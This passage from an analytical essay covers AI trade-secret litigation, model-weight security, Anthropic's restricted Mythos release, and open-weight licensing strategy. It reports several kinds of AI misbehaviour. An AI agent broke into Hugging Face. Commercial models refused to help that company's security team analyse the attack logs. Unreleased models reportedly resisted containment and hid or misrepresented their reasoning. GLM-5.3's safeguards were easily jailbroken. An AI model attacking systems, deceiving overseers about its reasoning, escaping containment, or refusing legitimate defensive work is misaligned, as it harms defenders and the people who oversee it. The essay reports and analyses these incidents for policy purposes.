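Li then invoked his right not to incriminate himself. On September 9 Lin ruled that Li had to appear for questioning but could refuse to answer particular questions. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had poached eight of its staff as part of a scheme to obtain source code, data-center designs and business plans. It accused a second engineer of copying code before he left for OpenAI, which replied that he had deleted the material before he started.

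Lin dismissed that suit on February 24, 2026, but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI," only to eight people who left around the same time. According to heise online's *No plausible claim*, she added that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but it had sued only OpenAI.

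On June 15 Lin dismissed the revised version of xAI's lawsuit for good. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI had pointed to OpenAI's efforts to work out where Li would best fit. Lin wrote that if such efforts counted as encouraging theft, employers could be liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work," as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports.

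Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI's early win against Li hurt its case against OpenAI. Because Li never started work there, xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI had used what he took. The early win was still more useful for limiting the spread of xAI's code than a win against OpenAI would have been, because it kept Li and the files away from a rival.

### Proving that a rival used the files

Neither ruling settles whether any of xAI's secrets reached OpenAI. If the case had continued, xAI would have had to show that a particular file influenced a particular model. That is difficult even for someone who can inspect the model, and OpenAI keeps its models and training code secret.

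Courts have sometimes inferred copying from how quickly a rival developed its product. In a 2019 case, the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive of founding a rival, AllRide, with stolen code. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day. An expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction.

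This reasoning works badly for language models, because rivals can also move quickly without stealing anything. Anthropic is rumored to have reproduced o1's method within two weeks. If it did, an expert like the one in WeRide might have called that impossible without theft too. xAI would have needed more distinctive evidence, such as an unusual bug that appears in both companies' products.

### What people carry in their heads

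A court can't make engineers forget what they learned at a former employer. In some American states, a company can block a former employee's new job by arguing that he will inevitably use its secrets there. California rejects that argument because accepting it would amount to a ban on working for a competitor, and the state doesn't enforce such bans in employment contracts. A company there has to show that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret improperly.

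*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) provides the best broad evidence on how much knowledge moves when staff change employers. It uses more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers moving among over 16,000 American companies, and estimates how a company's output depends on its own resources and on the AI investments of the companies it hires from. Hiring AI workers brought productivity gains two to three times as large as the equivalent gains from traditional IT, after adjusting for the number of workers.

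Workers who came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of constant experimentation made their next employer more productive. Hiring from other companies brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues think this is because flat, experimental companies train generalists, who understand how a whole system fits together.

Most of the 16,000 companies use AI rather than build frontier models, and the data end in 2023, so these results can't show how many months a former OpenAI researcher saves a rival. Companies that hire a lot of AI workers may also be better run. The study addresses this partly by using differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements.

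Among frontier developers, hiring may help the leaders more than the followers. Epoch AI notes that some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies, such as Mistral in France, but others leave universities for the richest labs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Knowledge also spreads through gossip, which probably helps the leading companies around San Francisco more than their distant competitors.

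### How companies keep secrets, and what it costs

High pay is the simplest defense against losing staff. Wang and colleagues cite reports that Meta offered leading researchers pay packages of $200 million to $500 million in 2025. If a month at the frontier is worth $500 million, as in the break-even example, a company recovers the cost of a $300 million researcher if that person saves it 18 days. Such hires are risky, though, and Meta laid off more than 600 people from its AI division that October.

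xAI tried to keep Li with money. It says it arranged his second share sale, for $2.2 million, partly because it wanted to retain him. Unsold shares give an employee a reason to stay, and by buying Li's, xAI may have made it easier for him to leave.

Confidentiality agreements cost a company almost nothing to write, but they restrict its staff considerably. xAI's covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage, and it still applies after the employee leaves. Under terms that broad, a researcher can't easily tell a secret from ordinary professional experience. Such agreements can also stop staff from criticizing the company. In 2024 it emerged that departing OpenAI staff had to promise never to disparage the company or else risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the policy after a public outcry.

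Non-compete agreements restrict people more. British courts can enforce them if they are reasonable, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some departing staff in Britain out of work for up to a year, on full pay. Followers now trail the frontier by four to seven months, so after a year away much of what these people knew will be out of date. The researcher also falls behind, and the field loses a year of that person's research. Lin's order briefly had a similar effect on Li in a state that doesn't allow non-competes.

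Companies also limit which staff can see or discuss sensitive work. Beck Reed Riden reports that xAI says it restricts Grok's code and data-center specifications to a small group, limits outside data transfers and watches for unusual downloads. The Financial Times reports that while OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss the project in shared office space only after checking that the other person had been told about it.

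Dividing up knowledge like this reduces what each departing employee can take, but it also slows research, because people repeat each other's failed experiments and nobody outside a group can spot its mistakes. The findings on flat companies suggest another drawback, because a company that stops training generalists leaves fewer for its rivals to hire but also has fewer itself. A very small company can hardly divide knowledge this way at all, because when about 20 engineers are building a frontier model, some of them have to understand most of it.

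Suppose, with invented numbers again, that dividing up the staff slows a 12-month project by 10%. The company loses 1.2 months of lead, worth $600 million at $500 million a month. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a serious leak that would shorten the lead by three months. The expected loss from leaks is then 0.6 months, or $300 million, so the company does better to leave its staff undivided and accept the risk. Dividing the staff would be worthwhile only if it slowed the project by less than 5%, or if the chance of a leak were above 40%.

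Restricting access to files doesn't protect conversations. In October 2026 a judge kept a former OpenAI engineer in custody on an unproven accusation that he had hidden a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia," according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

### Would the weights be safe from a state?

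The public accounts of Ding's and Li's cases concern code and documents, but a theft of model weights would spread AI capabilities more. In 2024 the research institute RAND defined five levels of security for weights. Level 2 should stop opportunistic professional hackers, Level 3 organized criminals and insiders, Level 4 routine operations by the most capable states, and Level 5 those states' highest-priority operations. RAND concluded that protection against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over the following years.

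The companies' stated protections fall short of that. Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said the standard should stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not state programs that specifically target the company. That month it also narrowed the standard to exclude insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. The standard probably wouldn't cover theft by an engineer with Li's level of access.

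Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework refers to RAND's levels. For models that could give serious help with hacking or weapons of mass destruction, it recommends the second level, which is meant only for protection against opportunistic criminals, though Google could choose to do more. It recommends higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

xAI said in its complaint against Li that its baseline was NIST 800-171, an American government standard for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. The government has a separate supplement, 800-172, for defending against the most capable and persistent attackers, and xAI didn't mention it. xAI also listed background checks, security training and encrypted laptops. If its account is true, none of this stopped Li from leaving with the code.

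Companies have a reason to spend less on security than it would take to keep out a state. They will pay to protect their own lead, but they won't bear most of the damage if an intelligence service uses a stolen model to break into another country's hospitals and power stations. Anyone who wants the weights protected well enough to prevent that will probably have to pay for some of the security or require it by law.

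## Claude Mythos: a model released only to selected users

A developer can also protect a model by choosing who may use it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to sell it to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model had also written many exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) with almost no human help.

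Anthropic gave access through a program called Project Glasswing. The named partners were cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), chip companies (Nvidia and Broadcom), security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the list price of Claude Opus 4.6.

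In this defender-first release, selected defenders get the model before anyone else so that they can repair their software before attackers have something similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The expansion added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wanted to offer the same capabilities to everyone eventually, but said that, as far as it knew, no developer had strong enough safeguards.

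### The same model with and without blocks

Later that month Anthropic was selling Fable 5, a model of this class, to the public and offering Mythos 5 to vetted partners, although a US export-control order soon interrupted access to both. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as hacking and biology. In other areas they hardly differ. On a test of scientific research, for example, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

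Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which also loosen the blocks on Anthropic's other models. Those models are now very capable too. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a test of simulated attacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic now mainly restricts permission to use its models for hacking. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview.

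OpenAI also has a defensive program, Daybreak, and makes versions of its models for security work, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. But it released GPT-5.5 itself to the public the same month Anthropic held back Mythos Preview.

Z.ai tried a much shorter defender-first release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on August 14 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks, while selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities and acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were public.

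### How long the lead lasted

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, since GPT-5.5 got similar scores on several hacking tests and its launch had not caused a disaster. They had often been looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

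The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called ranges. The best-known, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 and the early version of Mythos Preview each completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report. The version that Glasswing partners received succeeded in 6 of 10. That version also completed a second range that no earlier model had completed, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

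Other closed models caught up on The Last Ones within about four months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated in August, reports that four publicly released closed models had completed the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. One of the four may have been Anthropic's own Fable 5.

Those models come with safeguards. For an attacker, the more important date is when an equally good open-weight model appears, because users can remove its safeguards:

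| Open-weight model | Weights public in 2026 | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | Level with closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier; reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average |
| Kimi K3 | July 27 | Reached step 17 on average and finished once in 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August (planned) | Level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | Level with Mythos 5 on three newer ranges |

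The GLM-5.2 lag comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which also reports a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The GLM-5.3 figure comes from *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, October 2026), which uses Epoch AI's index. Both estimates are at least as long as the four-month lag Epoch AI found for general ability.

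*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) describes the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, either model could be much better than the other. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. The networks had no staff defending them, so these results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

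Anthropic considers Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. On this evidence, an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by November at the latest, about seven months after the April announcement. That is near the early end of Anthropic's forecast.

Anthropic declared the head start over sooner. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived." Their example was GLM-5.3, whose safeguards failed against simple tricks 64% to 100% of the time. But if Lee and Barry counted back from its release in August, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits like Mythos Preview, but probably not as well.

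### What defenders did with the time

By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Epoch AI found that the number of such vulnerabilities in public records for 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (trial attacks on its own systems) in under three weeks.

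It is less clear how much of this required Mythos. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI points out that $100 million in credits pays for a lot of searching, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. If so, part of the benefit came from Anthropic's money, and defenders could have had that part without a restricted model. Mythos Preview's clearest advantages were in writing exploits and in raising fewer false alarms, which saves a lot of time for the people who check the reports.

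A vulnerability also stays dangerous until users install the fix. In June Anthropic said that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. Releasing a fix can even help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into exploits that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

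Glasswing also reached few defenders. Anthropic's two announcements cover about 200 organizations in total, while the company thinks that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. Many partners write widely used code, which makes the shortfall less severe. Anthropic estimates that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

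### Whom does withholding delay?

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company that led the BLOOM project. The company's security team asked commercial frontier models to help analyze more than 17,000 of the agent's recorded actions. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. This slowed the team down, and it used GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. The restrictions did not hinder the agent, which ran mainly on an unreleased OpenAI model that OpenAI had been testing with reduced safeguards.

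*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically. Withholding an AI model delays only people who have no substitute for it. A state agency or an organized criminal group may be able to steal weights, distill a model, buy access through a middleman, or download a foreign competitor's model, but a volunteer maintainer or a small hospital often can't.

If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, the chance that it has one after *t* years is

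1 − *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>

Releasing the model raises that chance to 100% at once. With Commey's baseline rates, the results after one year are:

| | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding substitutes (λ) | 0.95 a year | 0.70 a year |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of having a substitute | 61% | 50% |
| Increase if the developer releases the model | 39 percentage points | 50 percentage points |

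So release adds more to the defenders, because more of them would otherwise have gone without.

The comparison assumes that the AI model is equally useful to both groups. Elsewhere in the baseline, Commey sets its usefulness at 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders. Applying these multipliers gives gains of 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders after a year, so defenders still gain slightly more. With these inputs, release adds more to attackers' capability at any point in the first seven months, and more to defenders' after that.

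Even a clear advantage for defenders wouldn't settle whether to release. The table leaves out casual attackers, who have little skill or money and almost no chance of finding a substitute on their own. Release would give them full access. It is also irreversible, since nobody can recall downloaded weights. In Commey's full comparison, society weighs the protection that defenders gain against the harm from both kinds of attacker and the loss of the option to change course.

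With the baseline inputs, the best policy is a defender-first release lasting 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Permanent restriction ranks third and release with minimal restrictions last. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, since it is close to the calculation's two-year limit. The ranking is also sensitive to the inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of cases, a defender-first release in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. Widening the input ranges raised permanent restriction's share to 32.3%, and narrowing them lowered it to 7.7%.

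These inputs are assumptions, not estimates from data. Nobody has measured how quickly criminal groups or hospitals find substitutes, so the 61% and 50% only illustrate an argument. The model also assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently, but when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, attackers and defenders could download them on the same day. Any difference between their rates therefore matters mainly in the months before an equally capable open-weight model appears.

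### When a head start works

For a defender-first release to work, the selected defenders must have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ a year and the restricted period lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

where λ is now the attackers' rate. Commey's baseline μ is 2.5, so an average defender takes just under five months. The table compares this with a slower defender, who takes two years on average, and keeps the attackers' rate at 0.95:

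| Restricted period | Defender who takes about 5 months | Defender who takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
| Seven months | 63% | 20% |
| One year | 70% | 26% |
| No limit | 72% | 34% |

The two-week row corresponds to Z.ai's delay, which gave even fast defenders little chance to act. Seven months is a reasonable figure for Mythos Preview, because Kimi K3.1 Pro gave everyone a substitute after that time. Extending the restriction from seven months to a year would have helped either defender by only six or seven percentage points, far less than speeding up the slow defender would have. Given the bottleneck Anthropic describes, paying people to check and install fixes is probably a better use of money than trying to extend the restriction.

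Hospitals are an example of a slow defender. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a critic of open release who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defenses that stop one attack can stop millions of others. Both could be right, because a fix in shared software protects everyone who installs it, but hospitals often install it late.

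### Security or business?

Restricting Mythos also had commercial advantages for Anthropic. Rivals can't distill a model they can't access, and few customers will object to the price of a model they can't get elsewhere. Anthropic could have had both motives, but they would lead to somewhat different behavior.

Anthropic's choice of early users fits the security explanation better than a fear of copying, which would have been a reason to keep the model from rivals. Anthropic gave it to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which makes the competing Gemini models. It also paid for much of the early use and gave access to open-source maintainers, who are unlikely to bring in much revenue. This evidence is weakened by two facts: partners who agree to vetting are easier to trust not to copy the model than anonymous buyers, and the credits cost Anthropic less than their list price.

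Since June, Anthropic has sold Fable to the public with hacking blocked, so a distiller can still copy the programming and office skills that most customers pay for. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of doing this to build Kimi K3. Anthropic's decision to sell a model with these skills is fairly strong evidence that preventing copying isn't the main reason for the restriction today. The first two months are harder to interpret because Anthropic withheld the whole model, including its ordinary programming ability. Anthropic said its safeguards weren't ready, but withholding the model also protected it from copying, so that could have been the aim too.

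Claude's safeguards against hacking may have made models trained on its answers worse at hacking. Kimi K3 was good at general tasks, but in 41 exploit-writing tasks it never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The leading closed models reached it in 20 of the 41 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. If so, the safeguards protected both the public and Anthropic's lead, but only until K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges a few months later.

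If Anthropic were profiting from scarcity, it would have had little reason to cut the price by 68%, unless its costs had fallen just as fast or rivals had forced it to. If its motive is security, it should widen access as substitute models appear, and it did open its three-level program a week after declaring that such models had arrived. The business explanation would become much more convincing if Anthropic still turned away legitimate security teams long after anyone could download an equally good model.

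The most useful evidence would be records of what happened after recipients got access. Commey would want to know how long each recipient took to deploy a working fix, how much of the exposed software the recipients covered, how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work, and when substitutes appeared. Without such records, outsiders can't distinguish a real head start from privileged access that never protected anyone. Anthropic's documents on how it chose the partners and what sales it expected to lose would also help.

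Even a sincere company may restrict access too little or too much for society's good, because it bears only part of the harm. In Commey's model, a company maximizes its profit minus χ times the total harm, where χ is the share of the harm it bears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that χ is 10% and that a wide release would earn $300 million more than restriction but cause $2 billion more in damage. The company would bear $200 million of the damage and still gain $100 million, so it would choose the wide release, and society as a whole would lose $1.7 billion. Now suppose instead that restriction would earn $300 million more, but that attacks would cause $2 billion more in damage because defenders lack the model. The company would again gain $100 million, so it would restrict access, and society would again lose $1.7 billion.

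### Keeping models inside the company

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted tighter limits than vetted access. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes arguments inside the two companies and among other researchers, based on accounts from more than two dozen people. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. The models have been hard to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Some people want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others think the companies should stop training new ones.

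One suggestion is that AI companies keep their strongest models internal and sell products built with them, for instance for business, science or mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefits, but not unrestricted use of the models.

Some employees fear that executives will put profits before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. It added that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

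Anthropic's point is sound, since the model behind the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use only. Keeping a model internal would stop customers from distilling it, but thieves could still take the weights, and rivals would still learn what is possible from any results the company announced. Outside defenders would lose the most. Glasswing gave about 200 organizations access to Mythos Preview several months before an open-weight model matched it. Under an internal-only policy, those organizations would have had to wait for the open-weight model, along with the attackers.

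## Open weights as a business choice: Meta and the Chinese developers

While some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep the strongest models inside the company, other developers let anyone download theirs. In November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A company that does this must expect to earn money in another way or believe it couldn't have charged much for the model.

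### Meta's changes of policy

According to Epoch AI, Zuckerberg argued in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that outside developers improve open models for free, that users can keep their data private, and that scrutiny by many people makes the models safer. Meta also had little to lose from releasing its models openly, since it earns its money from advertising.

Meta's next models were disappointing. Llama 4 Maverick, which it published in April 2025, scored 133.5 on the index that Epoch AI released that October, while an updated DeepSeek V3 from March scored 136.2. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, in favor of a closed one. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

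In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark through its apps and an API, without the weights. Epoch AI scored it at 155.1, one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and five ahead of GLM-5.1, though the margins of error overlap. Z.ai had released GLM-5.1 with open weights the day before. Meta stopped publishing its best weights at about the time it had a model worth paying for. A stronger model is also more dangerous, so the timing fits both a commercial motive and Zuckerberg's safety concerns.

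Four months later, Zuckerberg was arguing for openness again. On August 10, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under a permissive license, and said it would also give developers access to the stronger Muse Spark 1.2. In the accompanying essay, his main argument this time was that everyone else will be worse off if a few companies or governments control superintelligence (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*).

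Meta still didn't commit to publishing the weights of its best models. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In mid-October it launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, and a few days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, the model was at least two months old, and Meta had already released two stronger ones.

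Muse Spark Open is still a substantial release. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion per token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Lambert ranks it well ahead of any earlier American open-weight model but behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

The license requires products built on the model to display "Built with Muse," and a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate license to deploy it. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether anyone may safely train another model on those outputs. This is less generous than the principle Zuckerberg had used to defend distillation in his August essay, that "you can learn from anything you can observe."

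### Why Chinese developers publish

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2024 that keeping models closed gives a company only a temporary moat. He thought the lasting value was in his team, and that publishing earned respect and attracted talent. After DeepSeek released R1, other Chinese developers followed its example. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

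Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to open later ones, according to the technology blog Interconnected. People outside China then found that the open models were good and cheap for programming, and Moonshot, which almost nobody in the United States had heard of, became well known. Open weights also let a Chinese company reach some customers who won't send it confidential data but will run its model on their own machines.

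Moonshot was short of computing power too. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company had to stop accepting new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 in July 2026. A developer that keeps its model closed can serve only as many paying customers as its chips can handle. By publishing K3's weights on July 27, Moonshot let other companies serve the customers it couldn't.

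Moonshot also found a way to charge companies that sell access to K3. The license requires them to have an agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates have had revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. Nearly every large cloud provider is over that limit. Companies that only use K3 internally pay nothing. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) found seven companies offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, when the weights came out. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If they were paying Moonshot a share, they had little room to undercut it.

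Some hosts' terms now resemble those of the American developers. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the outputs to train or distill competing models. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Moonshot, Kimi's developer, of using their models' outputs in this way.

Other Chinese developers have become more restrictive as well. Alibaba, which sells hosting for its open Qwen models, has kept some of the stronger versions to itself since at least January 2025. A Chinese blogger, Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, points to MiniMax's M2.7 as another sign of the change. "Open weights" now covers quite different terms:

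| Model | What others may do |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Almost anything |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Almost anything, but products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display its name |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | As with K2, but larger companies that sell access need an agreement |
| MiniMax M2.7 (2026) | No commercial use without written permission |
| Muse Spark Open (2026) | Free for many companies, with conditions on products and outputs |
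| Qwen 3.6 Plus (2026) | API only, no weights |

These license terms restrain cloud providers, which take legal risk seriously, but they don't stop criminals from downloading the weights. A stricter license therefore protects the developer's revenue much more than it limits dangerous uses.

### American customers of Chinese models

The strategy has worked well enough to worry some members of Congress. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a programming tool, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, good and easy to adapt. The chairs see their use as a security risk and think the models would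 take years to remove later. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to have better American open models as an alternative.

Removal may not take years. On OpenRouter, a customer can switch models by changing one line of code, and the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But a company that has retrained a model on its own data and built its tests around that model would have much more to redo.

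Moonshot's new license also makes its models easier for the US government to restrict. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, argues that American courts might treat merely downloading weights as an exchange of information, which the government may have no power to ban. The government has more tools for blocking ordinary business transactions, such as a contract to share revenue with a Chinese company.

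### How far open models trail

Estimates of the lag range from three months to ten:

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| SemiAnalysis, models for agent work, August 2026 | 4.8 or 6 months |
| Public benchmarks, 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its lag figures are averages over several models. The lag of a single model is much less certain. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the margin of error runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI more than eight months apart.

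The last two rows come from a comparison across 17 benchmarks, each divided into score thresholds that are usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the number of months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. For example, R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview did. The lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions the public can't see, as on public ones.

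The most likely reason is that developers of open models train on public test questions, or on very similar ones. But part of the difference may come from how the models are tested. People who run private benchmarks often test Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host with a faulty setup can make a model look worse than it is.

In April, Lambert had warned against reading too much into a single number. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) argues that Chinese developers can keep up wherever they can buy or build practice environments that resemble the tests. Followers buy the same environments as the leading American developers, but later and at a steep discount. Lambert expects open models to have more trouble with specialized work in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the training data is private. He also thinks open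 models are strong and that it is wrong to attribute their success to overfitting.

The sources disagree about whether the gap is growing. In the comparison across 17 benchmarks, it was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. SemiAnalysis finds that it is shrinking. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, the first model of the current era. SemiAnalysis concludes that the time halves with each era. If the current era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, however, the time is six months, only 29% shorter than in the previous era.

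This method also measures how quickly followers reach the start of an era, and by then the leaders have moved on. It relies on public benchmarks, too. SemiAnalysis's combined score may even put Kimi K3 ahead of Claude Fable 5, released about a month earlier, but SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for their daily work.

Four months is probably about right for the kinds of tasks in public benchmarks, but eight to ten is a better guess for unfamiliar work. Lee and Barry's estimate of six to seven months for hacking falls in between.

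### How quickly a model loses its market

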